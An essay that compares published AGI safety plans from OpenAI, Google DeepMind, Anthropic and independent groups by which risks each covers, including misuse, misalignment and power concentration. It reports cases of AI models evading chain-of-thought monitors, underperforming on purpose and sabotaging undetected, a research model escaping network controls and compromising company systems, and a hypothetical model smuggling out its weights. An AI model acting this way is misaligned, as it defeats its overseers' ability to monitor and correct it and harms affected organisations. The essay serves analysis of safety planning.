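# Which risks AI developers and independent researchers plan for on the way to AGI

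## What an AGI plan is and how its risks are sorted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Several companies have said they intend to build it. An AGI plan is a published document about what those companies, governments or others should do to reach AGI safely. Some authors call their plan a playbook, a checklist or a roadmap. Some plans also cover superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at intellectual work. A plan's scope is the set of risks it tries to address. Plans differ in scope much more than one would expect from their shared subject.

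They also define AGI differently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, collects the main definitions in its briefing *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others prefer an economic measure, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person).

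Google DeepMind's main technical plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), concerns the fourth level, "Exceptional AGI", which is a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so it addresses a different kind of system from a plan that starts from superintelligence.

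### Who writes the plans, and for whom

Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish several kinds of document that could count as an AGI plan. Leaders sign statements of purpose, such as *Built for broad benefit*, the June 2026 plan for OpenAI (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Safety teams write research agendas, of which the DeepMind paper is a detailed example. Most leading companies also have a safety framework, a policy that ties a measured capability to a required safeguard. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, the framework requires tighter security or restrictions on release.

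Independent plans come from people who do not speak for a developer, and they usually recommend what others should do. The checklist *What AI companies should do* calls for each developer to have a plan for AGI "beyond just making the AGI safe". One option is to solve the safety problem and then hand decisions to a democratic process. Other plans address governments. An essay covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a deal between all major world powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan "is no plan at all" if it fails when the head of an AI company refuses it.

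BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has a strict test for AGI plans and thinks most existing ones fail it. A plan must answer "who does what, when, how and why?", so a list of goals or desirable characteristics does not pass. It must also be sufficient, meaning that the world would be in a good state if people carried out every action in it. For BlueDot, a sufficient plan covers at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes).

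The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, reaches a similar conclusion. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that AGI stays aligned or under control, though it found that all three regularly update their research and planning on the subject. This is a little harsh on DeepMind, because the institute lists the company's paper but treats it as the safety team's research agenda.

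It also predates OpenAI's plan, which Altman and Pachocki published on June 8, 2026. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Including the plan would probably have made little difference. It has three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Its only date is March 2028, by which OpenAI believes AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research. On how to keep such systems aligned, Altman and Pachocki mainly say they expect AI to help with the research. By BlueDot's test, that is closer to a goal than a plan.

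### Why scope matters

A risk that falls within a developer's scope tends to get a budget and a person in charge. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, this was an early part of a $25 billion commitment. Fortune (2026) reported that the money is for life science and health research, and for softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. OpenAI also announced that Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, would become the foundation's Head of AI Resilience, a role that includes young people's safety, biosecurity and the testing of AI models. These announcements came before the June plan, which also uses the term "AI resilience". In the plan, Altman and Pachocki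 use it for the organisations and systems that help society withstand AI-driven disruption and recover from it, as seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests did for cars.

Conversely, there seem to be few jobs working on a risk that has no developed plan. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks that problem among the most pressing in the world. But it advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because thinking about it is at such an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire.

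What a plan covers can also become law. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, 2025, an archive of AI legislation). The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must now publish a framework and comply with it.

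The frameworks have to deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
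- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These are close to the risks that developers were already planning for. The list does not include a person or company using AI to gain power over others, and the definition explicitly excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer can comply fully without addressing either.

### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas by what it would take to prevent them. Defending against a malicious person requires different measures from defending against a malicious machine, whether the harm is a cyberattack or an epidemic, so they ask which actor, if any, has bad intent.

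| Area | Definition | Example | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A model gives confident answers that stand up to human checks, although it knows they are wrong | The AI is an adversary |
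| Mistakes | A short series of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the system did not know would follow | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control | Incentives, culture and the like |

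The word "knowingly" in the second row has a very broad meaning. A harm counts as misalignment when its cause lies in the system or its training and the designers would not endorse that cause. A model that rejects loan applicants because of their protected status is therefore misaligned, even if it cannot put the bias into words. If a model tells someone at a funeral a joke about death, and nobody had told the model about the funeral, the harm counts as a mistake because its cause lies in the surroundings.

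Under this definition, misalignment includes much ordinary bias and flattery. The paper's greatest concern is a narrower case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers did not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.

Mistakes happen quickly, over a few outputs, while structural harms, which no human or AI intends, build up slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. The DeepMind plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out the other two risks on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks are mostly beyond a developer's reach.

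They warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. This would involve both misuse and misalignment, and the authors would start by applying the defences against both.

METR instead sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The California legislature's findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and include loss of control among the examples. These labels are simpler, but they don't clearly separate a system that fails from one that works against its makers, which is the distinction a safety engineer most needs.

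### Whose intent counts

In misuse, the user goes against what the developer intends, and in misalignment, the AI does. Defining both risks by the developer's intent is sensible for the developer's own engineers, who need a standard to test a model against and can easily find out what their employer intends. This approach works as long as the developer's intent is not itself the source of the danger.

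Some harms may not fit the categories of misuse, misalignment, mistakes or structural risks. Suppose the head of an AI company has a model that reliably does what the company wants, and orders it to help gain illegitimate power, perhaps by secretly breaking into a government's computers and collecting material to blackmail officials. If the model complies, this does not look like misuse, because the user giving the order also directs the developer and so isn't defying the developer's intent. The model is not misaligned, because it is obeying, and it has not made a mistake, because it knew what would follow and the leader wanted exactly that. The harm is not structural either, because somebody intended it and changing that one person's behaviour would have prevented it.

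If risks are sorted by shared remedy, as Shah and colleagues intend, a company leader who misuses the company's own model needs a separate group. The DeepMind defences against misuse consist largely of keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, by training models to refuse, monitoring and vetting users, and securing the weights. At most companies the leader has authority over the people who run all of these defences, and can have them retrain a model that refuses. A leader who breaks the company's rules is still arguably misusing the model like any other user, because the company's intent also depends on its board, its charter and its published rules for how its models should behave. Misuse is plainly the right category for a low-ranking employee who steals a model.

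This risk is usually called power concentration, which means a small group gaining control over others that no court, voter, rival or colleague can check. Its most extreme form is an AI-enabled coup. DeepMind's paper notes under misuse that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help, and under structural risks that AI could make dictatorships more stable. Neither remark leads to a plan for the case where the bad actor runs the developer.

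SB 53 has the same gap. The leader's model has not evaded the control of its developer or user, and it acts under close human oversight. The scheme is therefore not a "catastrophic risk" unless it involves a weapon of mass destruction, however much power the leader gains. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the leader, but developers do not have to prepare for such a case in their frameworks.

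The category is well established outside the companies. BlueDot has a similar one, "authoritarianism". The Future of Life Institute expects developers to have reliable protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power, and to specify how they will prevent extreme concentrations of power if AI replaces human workers. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, begins by supposing that researchers have solved alignment and AI reliably does what its operators want. In that scenario, the operators hold immense power because they need other people less and less.

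The published plans take three broad positions. Developers' public plans focus on sharing the benefits of AI, preventing misuse and helping society adapt. Many independent plans are almost entirely about misalignment. A third group of authors worries most that the people who run AI companies, or governments working with them, will gain unchecked power. These positions overlap. Altman and Pachocki write that they do not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, and the DeepMind paper discusses misalignment at length. The essay that Axios covered addresses loss of control, concentrated power and mass job loss.

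## Developers' public plans for sharing benefits and helping society adapt

In their public plans, developers argue that AGI will do an enormous amount of good, that people and institutions will cope with it better if it arrives in steps, and that AI is safer in many hands than in a few. OpenAI has made all three arguments since 2023. More recently, it has also written a good deal about what the rest of society should do.

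### How large the benefits could be

The most detailed account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone for weeks if necessary, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

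Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help in each field and what else would hold progress back. Experiments on living cells take time no matter how clever the experimenter is, some data does not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore rejects the idea of an overnight transformation and covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

Amodei expects the largest gains in biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talented researchers is what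 holds biology back, AI could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more.

Amodei is less confident about economics and politics. In the essay's "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from Amodei's figure of about $2,000 per person, income would reach about $12,400 after ten years at that rate, so catching up would probably take the full ten years. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. Amodei expects the present economic system to stop making sense once AI does almost everything well and cheaply, and offers only guesses about what would replace it.

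Amodei also gives a reason not to spend much effort on planning for benefits. He says market forces will deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's actions now can greatly change the risks, so Anthropic mostly talks about risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he later described the first essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers. The first essay describes the outcome a plan would aim for but leaves the plan itself to others.

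OpenAI has similar hopes but trusts markets less. In *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter from April 2026, it argued that markets normally spread prosperity well but may not be enough when a new technology creates risks that existing institutions cannot manage. Amodei partly agrees, at least about poor countries, where he says rapid growth is "not what happens by default".

### The argument for gradual release

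OpenAI argued for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It expected AGI to bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", but thought the potential benefits were too great for society to stop development forever. The document is now mostly of historical interest, but OpenAI still relies on its argument for gradual release.

OpenAI argued for releasing a series of weaker systems before AGI. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, it wrote, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". A company that built AGI in private and then released it would have one chance to get everything right. With gradual releases, it could find problems while they were still small. Governments would have time to write regulations, economies would have time to adapt, and people could work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

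OpenAI said it would significantly change its approach if releases began to do too much to help malicious people, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race.

In a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, developers can practise only by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they are, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. On this newer view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

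The disagreement is therefore partly about whether lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI accepts that they may not, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) cites GPT-2 in support of applying such lessons, because the worry about releasing it was in retrospect "misplaced" and led OpenAI to gradual release. But the company's excessive caution with one weak model is not much evidence about a model that could help someone create a new pathogen, a possibility Altman raises in the same post.

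In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander objected that giving society time to adjust calls for a much slower pace than OpenAI's. He argued that a developer with that aim would release one system, then wait until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

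Alexander thought this left out a risk that OpenAI itself was creating. A harmless chatbot can still do damage if its success makes everyone else build faster, because researchers then have less time to learn how to control the dangerous systems that come later. Alexander noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave eight years for this research instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the forecasters had somewhat overreacted.

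Alexander also guessed that OpenAI might reply with two arguments. One is that a careful developer ahead of its rivals can slow down only once before they catch up, so it should wait until AI systems are dangerous enough to be worth studying. The other is that if researchers find the easy improvements now, later progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Both arguments present speed as a solution to a problem that includes the race itself. They also depend on the developer keeping its lead and then giving it up at the right moment. Alexander doubted that OpenAI could keep its lead, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched its language models within months.

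I think Alexander is right that the 2023 argument is a good one against developing AGI in secret, but that it gives no reason to release new systems as fast as a company can build them. OpenAI partly conceded this in the same document. It wrote that slower progress towards superintelligence would be easier to make safe, and that developers might need to slow down "to give society enough time to adapt" even if they had solved alignment. It did not say how to tell when a slowdown was needed.

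### From gradual release to resilience

By November 2025 OpenAI was paying more attention to what happens outside the company. In *AI progress and recommendations* it described two ways AI might develop. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, people have time to adapt, and conventional policy should work. In the second, superintelligence arrives and spreads faster than anything before it. In that case, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much and expected to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, particularly on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself.

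In either case, OpenAI wanted what it calls a resilience ecosystem, modeled on cybersecurity. The internet's risks fell to a level society could live with because many people built encryption, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, not because of any single company or law.

Altman calls resilience an expansion of gradual release. If a model makes it easier to create a pathogen, the developer's safeguards may not be enough, because someone else's model may lack them. Society then needs defences against any pathogen, whoever made it. Altman adds that resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company still has to do technical work on alignment.

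The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme puts money behind the idea. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that the foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". It was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote, and had chosen four areas to start with:

- biosecurity, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and earlier detection of outbreaks;
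- cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks;
- the safety of AI models, including independent institutions to test them;
- the effects of AI on young people, beginning with independent research.

The foundation has a separate programme for jobs and the economy. None of the four areas deals with a small group using AI to gain power, although Zaremba expects to add more areas over time.

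Zaremba's historical examples are fire and electricity. Cities burned before they had hydrants and building codes, and electricity killed workers and bystanders before insulated wires and circuit breakers. Both technologies became safe because societies survived the accidents and learned from them. This is encouraging for harms that are limited and repeated, such as most cyberattacks, but less so for a harm that leaves nobody able to correct it. Zaremba also acknowledges that society has only years to build resilience to AI, whereas resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades.

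### Proposals for sharing the gains

OpenAI's most detailed proposals on benefit sharing are in a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, released on April 6, 2026. In passages that Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI names five risks, including misaligned systems that evade human control and the concentration of power and wealth. The paper makes twenty proposals, eleven on the economy and nine on resilience, and most of them match one of the five risks fairly well.

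| Risk that OpenAI names | Proposals that bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI disrupts jobs and whole industries | Cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold; benefits that follow workers from job to job; more jobs in care and education |
| Bad actors misuse AI | Tools to detect and prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology; a system for reporting incidents to the authorities |
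| Misaligned systems evade human control | Audits of the most capable models; "containment playbooks", or coordinated plans for limiting the harm from an uncontrolled system |
| Governments or institutions use AI to undermine democratic values | Legal and technical limits on government use of AI, with more oversight |
| Power and wealth become more concentrated | A public wealth fund; taxes that fall more on capital and AI-driven gains; affordable access to AI; company governance with accountability to the public interest |

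The wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. According to The Decoder, it would invest in long-term assets in AI companies and the broader economy. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, people who lost wages would still own some of that capital through the fund. The tax proposal responds to the same shift, since governments that rely on taxing wages would otherwise lose revenue just as more people needed support.

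OpenAI warns that the gains from AI could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", even as AI becomes more widely used. But its proposals address concentrated wealth in much more detail than concentrated power. A wealth fund, for example, can pay every citizen a dividend without giving them a say in what an AI company does. The proposal aimed at AI companies themselves would "encourage" them to adopt governance structures that make them accountable to the public interest.

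Critics considered the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, accused OpenAI of doublespeak in a paper that promises to "keep people first". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was also wary of the company's self-interest, but argued that the proposals deserved serious attention because public institutions had produced nothing as comprehensive.

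OpenAI's priorities are easier to check than its motives. It called the twenty ideas "early and exploratory", offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them, and had received more than 400 responses by June 9. Its policy agenda of June 3 (OpenAI, 2026) lists what it supports now. On the safety of advanced models, it backs state laws such as SB 53 and wants a federal law that would require a government centre to evaluate the most capable models and would override state laws on the same risks.

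OpenAI says policymakers should "begin considering" containment playbooks and international governance bodies. It puts wealth funds, tax reform and portable benefits in a "more ambitious" agenda that it says it is committed to developing with policymakers. For now, its concrete economic policies are mostly about training, AI literacy and wider access to AI tools, so the proposals that would redistribute the most money are the furthest from becoming law.

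### The plan of June 2026

Altman and Pachocki published their plan for OpenAI five days after the policy agenda. They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light and pumps were useful at once, but the larger effects came from what people later did with electricity. They say OpenAI, first a research laboratory and then a product company, is now entering a third phase, in which its main task is to make advanced AI cheap, safe and easy enough for everyone to use.

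The plan's three goals follow from this, though some are described in more detail than others. The automated AI researcher is meant to speed up research and do a growing share of it while remaining "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI systems that do AI research will determine the pace of progress.

They want faster economic growth and an opportunity for everyone to have "a meaningful share" of it, but they do not mention the wealth fund or any other mechanism from the April paper. They want people to use the personal AGI however they choose. They reject automating everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous, and want people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

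The first goal, an automated researcher, fits badly with the argument for gradual release, which depends on society having time to adapt to each system before the next one arrives. An automated researcher would shorten that time. Altman and Pachocki argue that it would also speed up alignment research, and they acknowledge that faster technical progress makes public coordination more important. They may be right about alignment research, but speeding it up would not help schools, courts or labour markets adapt faster.

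They propose an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its aims would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep up. They think this has to be international because any one company or country would find it hard to escape commercial and national competition.

This partly answers Alexander's objection, since a company that profits from the next release would no longer decide whether to wait. Altman and Pachocki say only that such an organisation should "ultimately" exist. They do not say which countries would have to join, what would trigger a slowdown, or what OpenAI would do if the automated researcher were ready before the organisation existed.

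### Access as a protection against concentrated power

Altman and Pachocki see wide access to AI as a safety measure as well as a benefit. They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that distributing it widely lets more of the world help build defences against AI's risks. The argument is strongest for a world in which only one company or government has AGI. Hospitals, newspapers, opposition parties and smaller countries would then all depend on its goodwill. If they had capable AI of their own, they could find weaknesses in their computer systems, check official claims and compete. OpenAI made a shorter version of this argument in 2023, when it expected wider access to lead to "decentralized power".

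Altman and Pachocki write that the future will not be good if a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside". They mainly propose giving everyone access, which leaves open whether access to a company's product amounts to power over the company. They also mention open ecosystems and public oversight, but do not develop either. Altman had gone further in April, writing that access was not enough and that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. Neither document identifies these decisions or explains how a public vote or institution would bind OpenAI.

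In the June plan, OpenAI names no specific check on its own leaders. It does not specify who inside the company may use its strongest models, for what purposes, or who could stop a chief executive who misused them. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI was more specific about its structure, citing a nonprofit that could override its commercial interests and a cap on shareholders' returns. It also said developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

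The nonprofit still controls the company after a restructuring in October 2025, so a check exists even though the plan does not mention one. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight intended under the agreements.

OpenAI's definition of misuse would cover a chief executive who used a model to seize power. *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse as people applying AI "in ways that violate laws and democratic values". Unlike Google DeepMind's definition, it does not require them to act against the developer's intent. But the post's example of concentrated political power is authoritarian regimes that use AGI more effectively than democracies.

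Amodei worries about the same regimes but would use access differently. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and restricting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until its opponents preferred accepting the same bargain to competing.

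Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a personal AGI, whereas under Amodei's "entente" strategy a country's share of the benefits depends partly on its government's allegiance. The entente offers more protection against a foreign autocracy that gets ahead, but it also puts the most powerful AI under the control of a few governments and the companies that supply them. Amodei writes that these governments and companies would need to cooperate closely.

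## Developers' technical plans against misuse and misalignment

Developers' technical documents cover different subjects from their public plans. They deal mainly with misuse and misalignment, and contain little about jobs, dividends or access to AI. They also have a narrower purpose, which is to determine how a company tests and protects a model and when it holds the model back.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper is among the most detailed of these documents. Shah and colleagues limit it to "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A developer can't wait for such harm to happen before learning how to prevent it, so it has to prepare before there is clear evidence that a model could cause it.

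Four assumptions about how AI will develop shape the plan:

- Nothing in current methods stops AI at human ability. People will therefore need help from AI to supervise systems that are more capable than they are.
- Very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The authors prefer safeguards that fit into the way companies already train models, even though slower lines of research might give stronger guarantees.
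- AI that does research could speed up the development of better AI, which would leave people little time to notice a problem and react.
- Abilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. A developer can therefore test its safeguards on each model before the next.

The fourth assumption resembles OpenAI's case for gradual release but is weaker, because it doesn't limit how fast AI can progress in calendar time. If AI made research ten times faster, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Developers could still learn from intermediate models, but they would have much less time to study each one.

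### Keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors

In the DeepMind plan, work on misuse begins with threat modelling, in which the developer works out who might use a model to cause severe harm, how they would do it, and which of the model's abilities they would need. The developer then creates tasks that test for these abilities and sets a score above which misuse becomes plausible. If a model scores lower, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is not capable enough to enable such harm, and the plan requires no further safeguards.

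If a model scores above that level, the developer adds refusal training, monitoring and user vetting. Removing the dangerous ability would be better, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do it, and it might also spoil legitimate uses.

The developer must also stop anyone from stealing the weights, since a thief could run the model without the company's monitoring or restrictions. One suggested measure is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own, which would constrain dishonest employees as well as outside hackers.

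A red team, a group that attacks the system on purpose, then tries to get past these defences. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so the plan is to give the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to turn this into an estimate of the overall risk.

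### Two lines of defence against misalignment

The first line of defence is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Training depends on someone judging the model's behaviour, which becomes difficult when its work is too complex for a person to check. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge this behaviour, for example by pointing out flaws in another system's answer. The developer uses these judgements to improve the model, and also has to find out which tasks need oversight so that the model behaves well in situations that differ from its training.

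The second line of defence is designed to work even if the first has failed. Developers borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may secretly be working for someone else. They give the model access only to what it needs and use other systems to monitor what it does. Researchers call this approach AI control. However, a developer may not want to train the model on what the monitor finds, because the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

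A second line of defense is useful because it can work even if nobody knows whether the first one did. But the two lines are not fully independent, because both rely on AI to check AI, and a weakness shared by the checking systems could undermine both.

Shah and colleagues also expect monitoring to improve as AI becomes more capable, but evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

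In most of these tests, people instructed the model to hide. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Still, greater capability helps the monitored model as well as the monitor. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

### Why DeepMind leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Their remedies are to make AI more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, verify separately that its actions are safe, and introduce it in stages.

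This is mostly convincing, partly because the paper's broad definition of misalignment already covers many ordinary errors. Engineers have long experience with the remaining errors, in which a system lacks information about its surroundings.

Safety engineering may not be enough to prevent severe harm from AI mistakes. Human errors are usually independent of one another, whereas thousands of copies of one model, running in many organisations, may all make the same mistake at once. Safety engineering has also relied heavily on learning from accidents, as when investigators made aircraft safer by studying crashes. The DeepMind paper assumes that developers can't learn about severe harm in this way. Small mistakes can serve as warnings only if they resemble the large ones. Keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes also depends on customers and armed forces that may have strong reasons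 to use it there.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because they see them as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach. Many also require new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to supply. They do not claim that structural risks are unlikely, and they add that technical work can help indirectly. For instance, if developers can train a model to follow almost any standard, governments can set standards that would be too vague to enforce on ordinary software.

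AI developers can do something about at least some structural risks, although no AI company can redesign the tax system or decide how courts should use AI. A developer is one of the organisations whose interaction produces these risks, and it decides how fast to release models and how much of its own work to hand over to them. The paper names one such risk, a "race to the bottom on safety" caused by competition, which its authors hope to help prevent by building agreement on standards.

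The exclusion also matters more if the rest of the plan succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that solving alignment "in every useful sense" would still leave extreme competitive pressure to give AI systems more autonomy and authority. Each company or agency that did so would gain an advantage, and people as a whole would gradually lose influence. The argument applies to DeepMind's plan too. People have more reason to hand decisions to a reliable system, so better alignment could speed up this loss of influence.

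DeepMind's focus on technical solutions is therefore defensible only if someone else takes on governance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are "only half of the picture" and that effective governance is the other half, but they do not say who should provide it.

### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

OpenAI's recent technical documents followed a serious failure in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk.

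In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on September 28, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now because AI models at each new level of ability behave less predictably than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

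The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Customers do not yet have the model at this stage, so they can hardly misuse it. The guidelines go further in one respect than the existing rules in OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its highest danger level, Critical. For models at the next level down, High, it requires them before release.

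In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI divides a model's whole life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

Plans for the research stage deal almost entirely with misalignment. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, so it also isolates and monitors its models, and trains the most capable ones without internet access. Research can also be riskier than ordinary use because of its scale. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 AI agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

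OpenAI also changed how it stops a model after a second, smaller breach. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

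In the second stage, employees use the model for their ordinary work, and it can access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk and tests the model's alignment before this stage begins. It also applies the automatic filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, so they cover some misuse by employees.

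Misuse becomes a main focus only at the third stage, public release, when many more people use the model and some of them intend harm. OpenAI adds tests by outside organisations for its most capable models. After release, it looks for patterns of abuse across accounts and investigates misaligned behaviour by the model.

The only harms named in the headings for the three stages are misuse and misalignment. The account in 日本時事新聞 describes no measures against mass unemployment, gradual loss of human influence, or a senior person at OpenAI using its internal models for private ends. Some of the safeguards might still help in the last case, since OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models and any employee can propose making an incident public. But if people disagree about publishing it, an internal group of OpenAI leaders decides.

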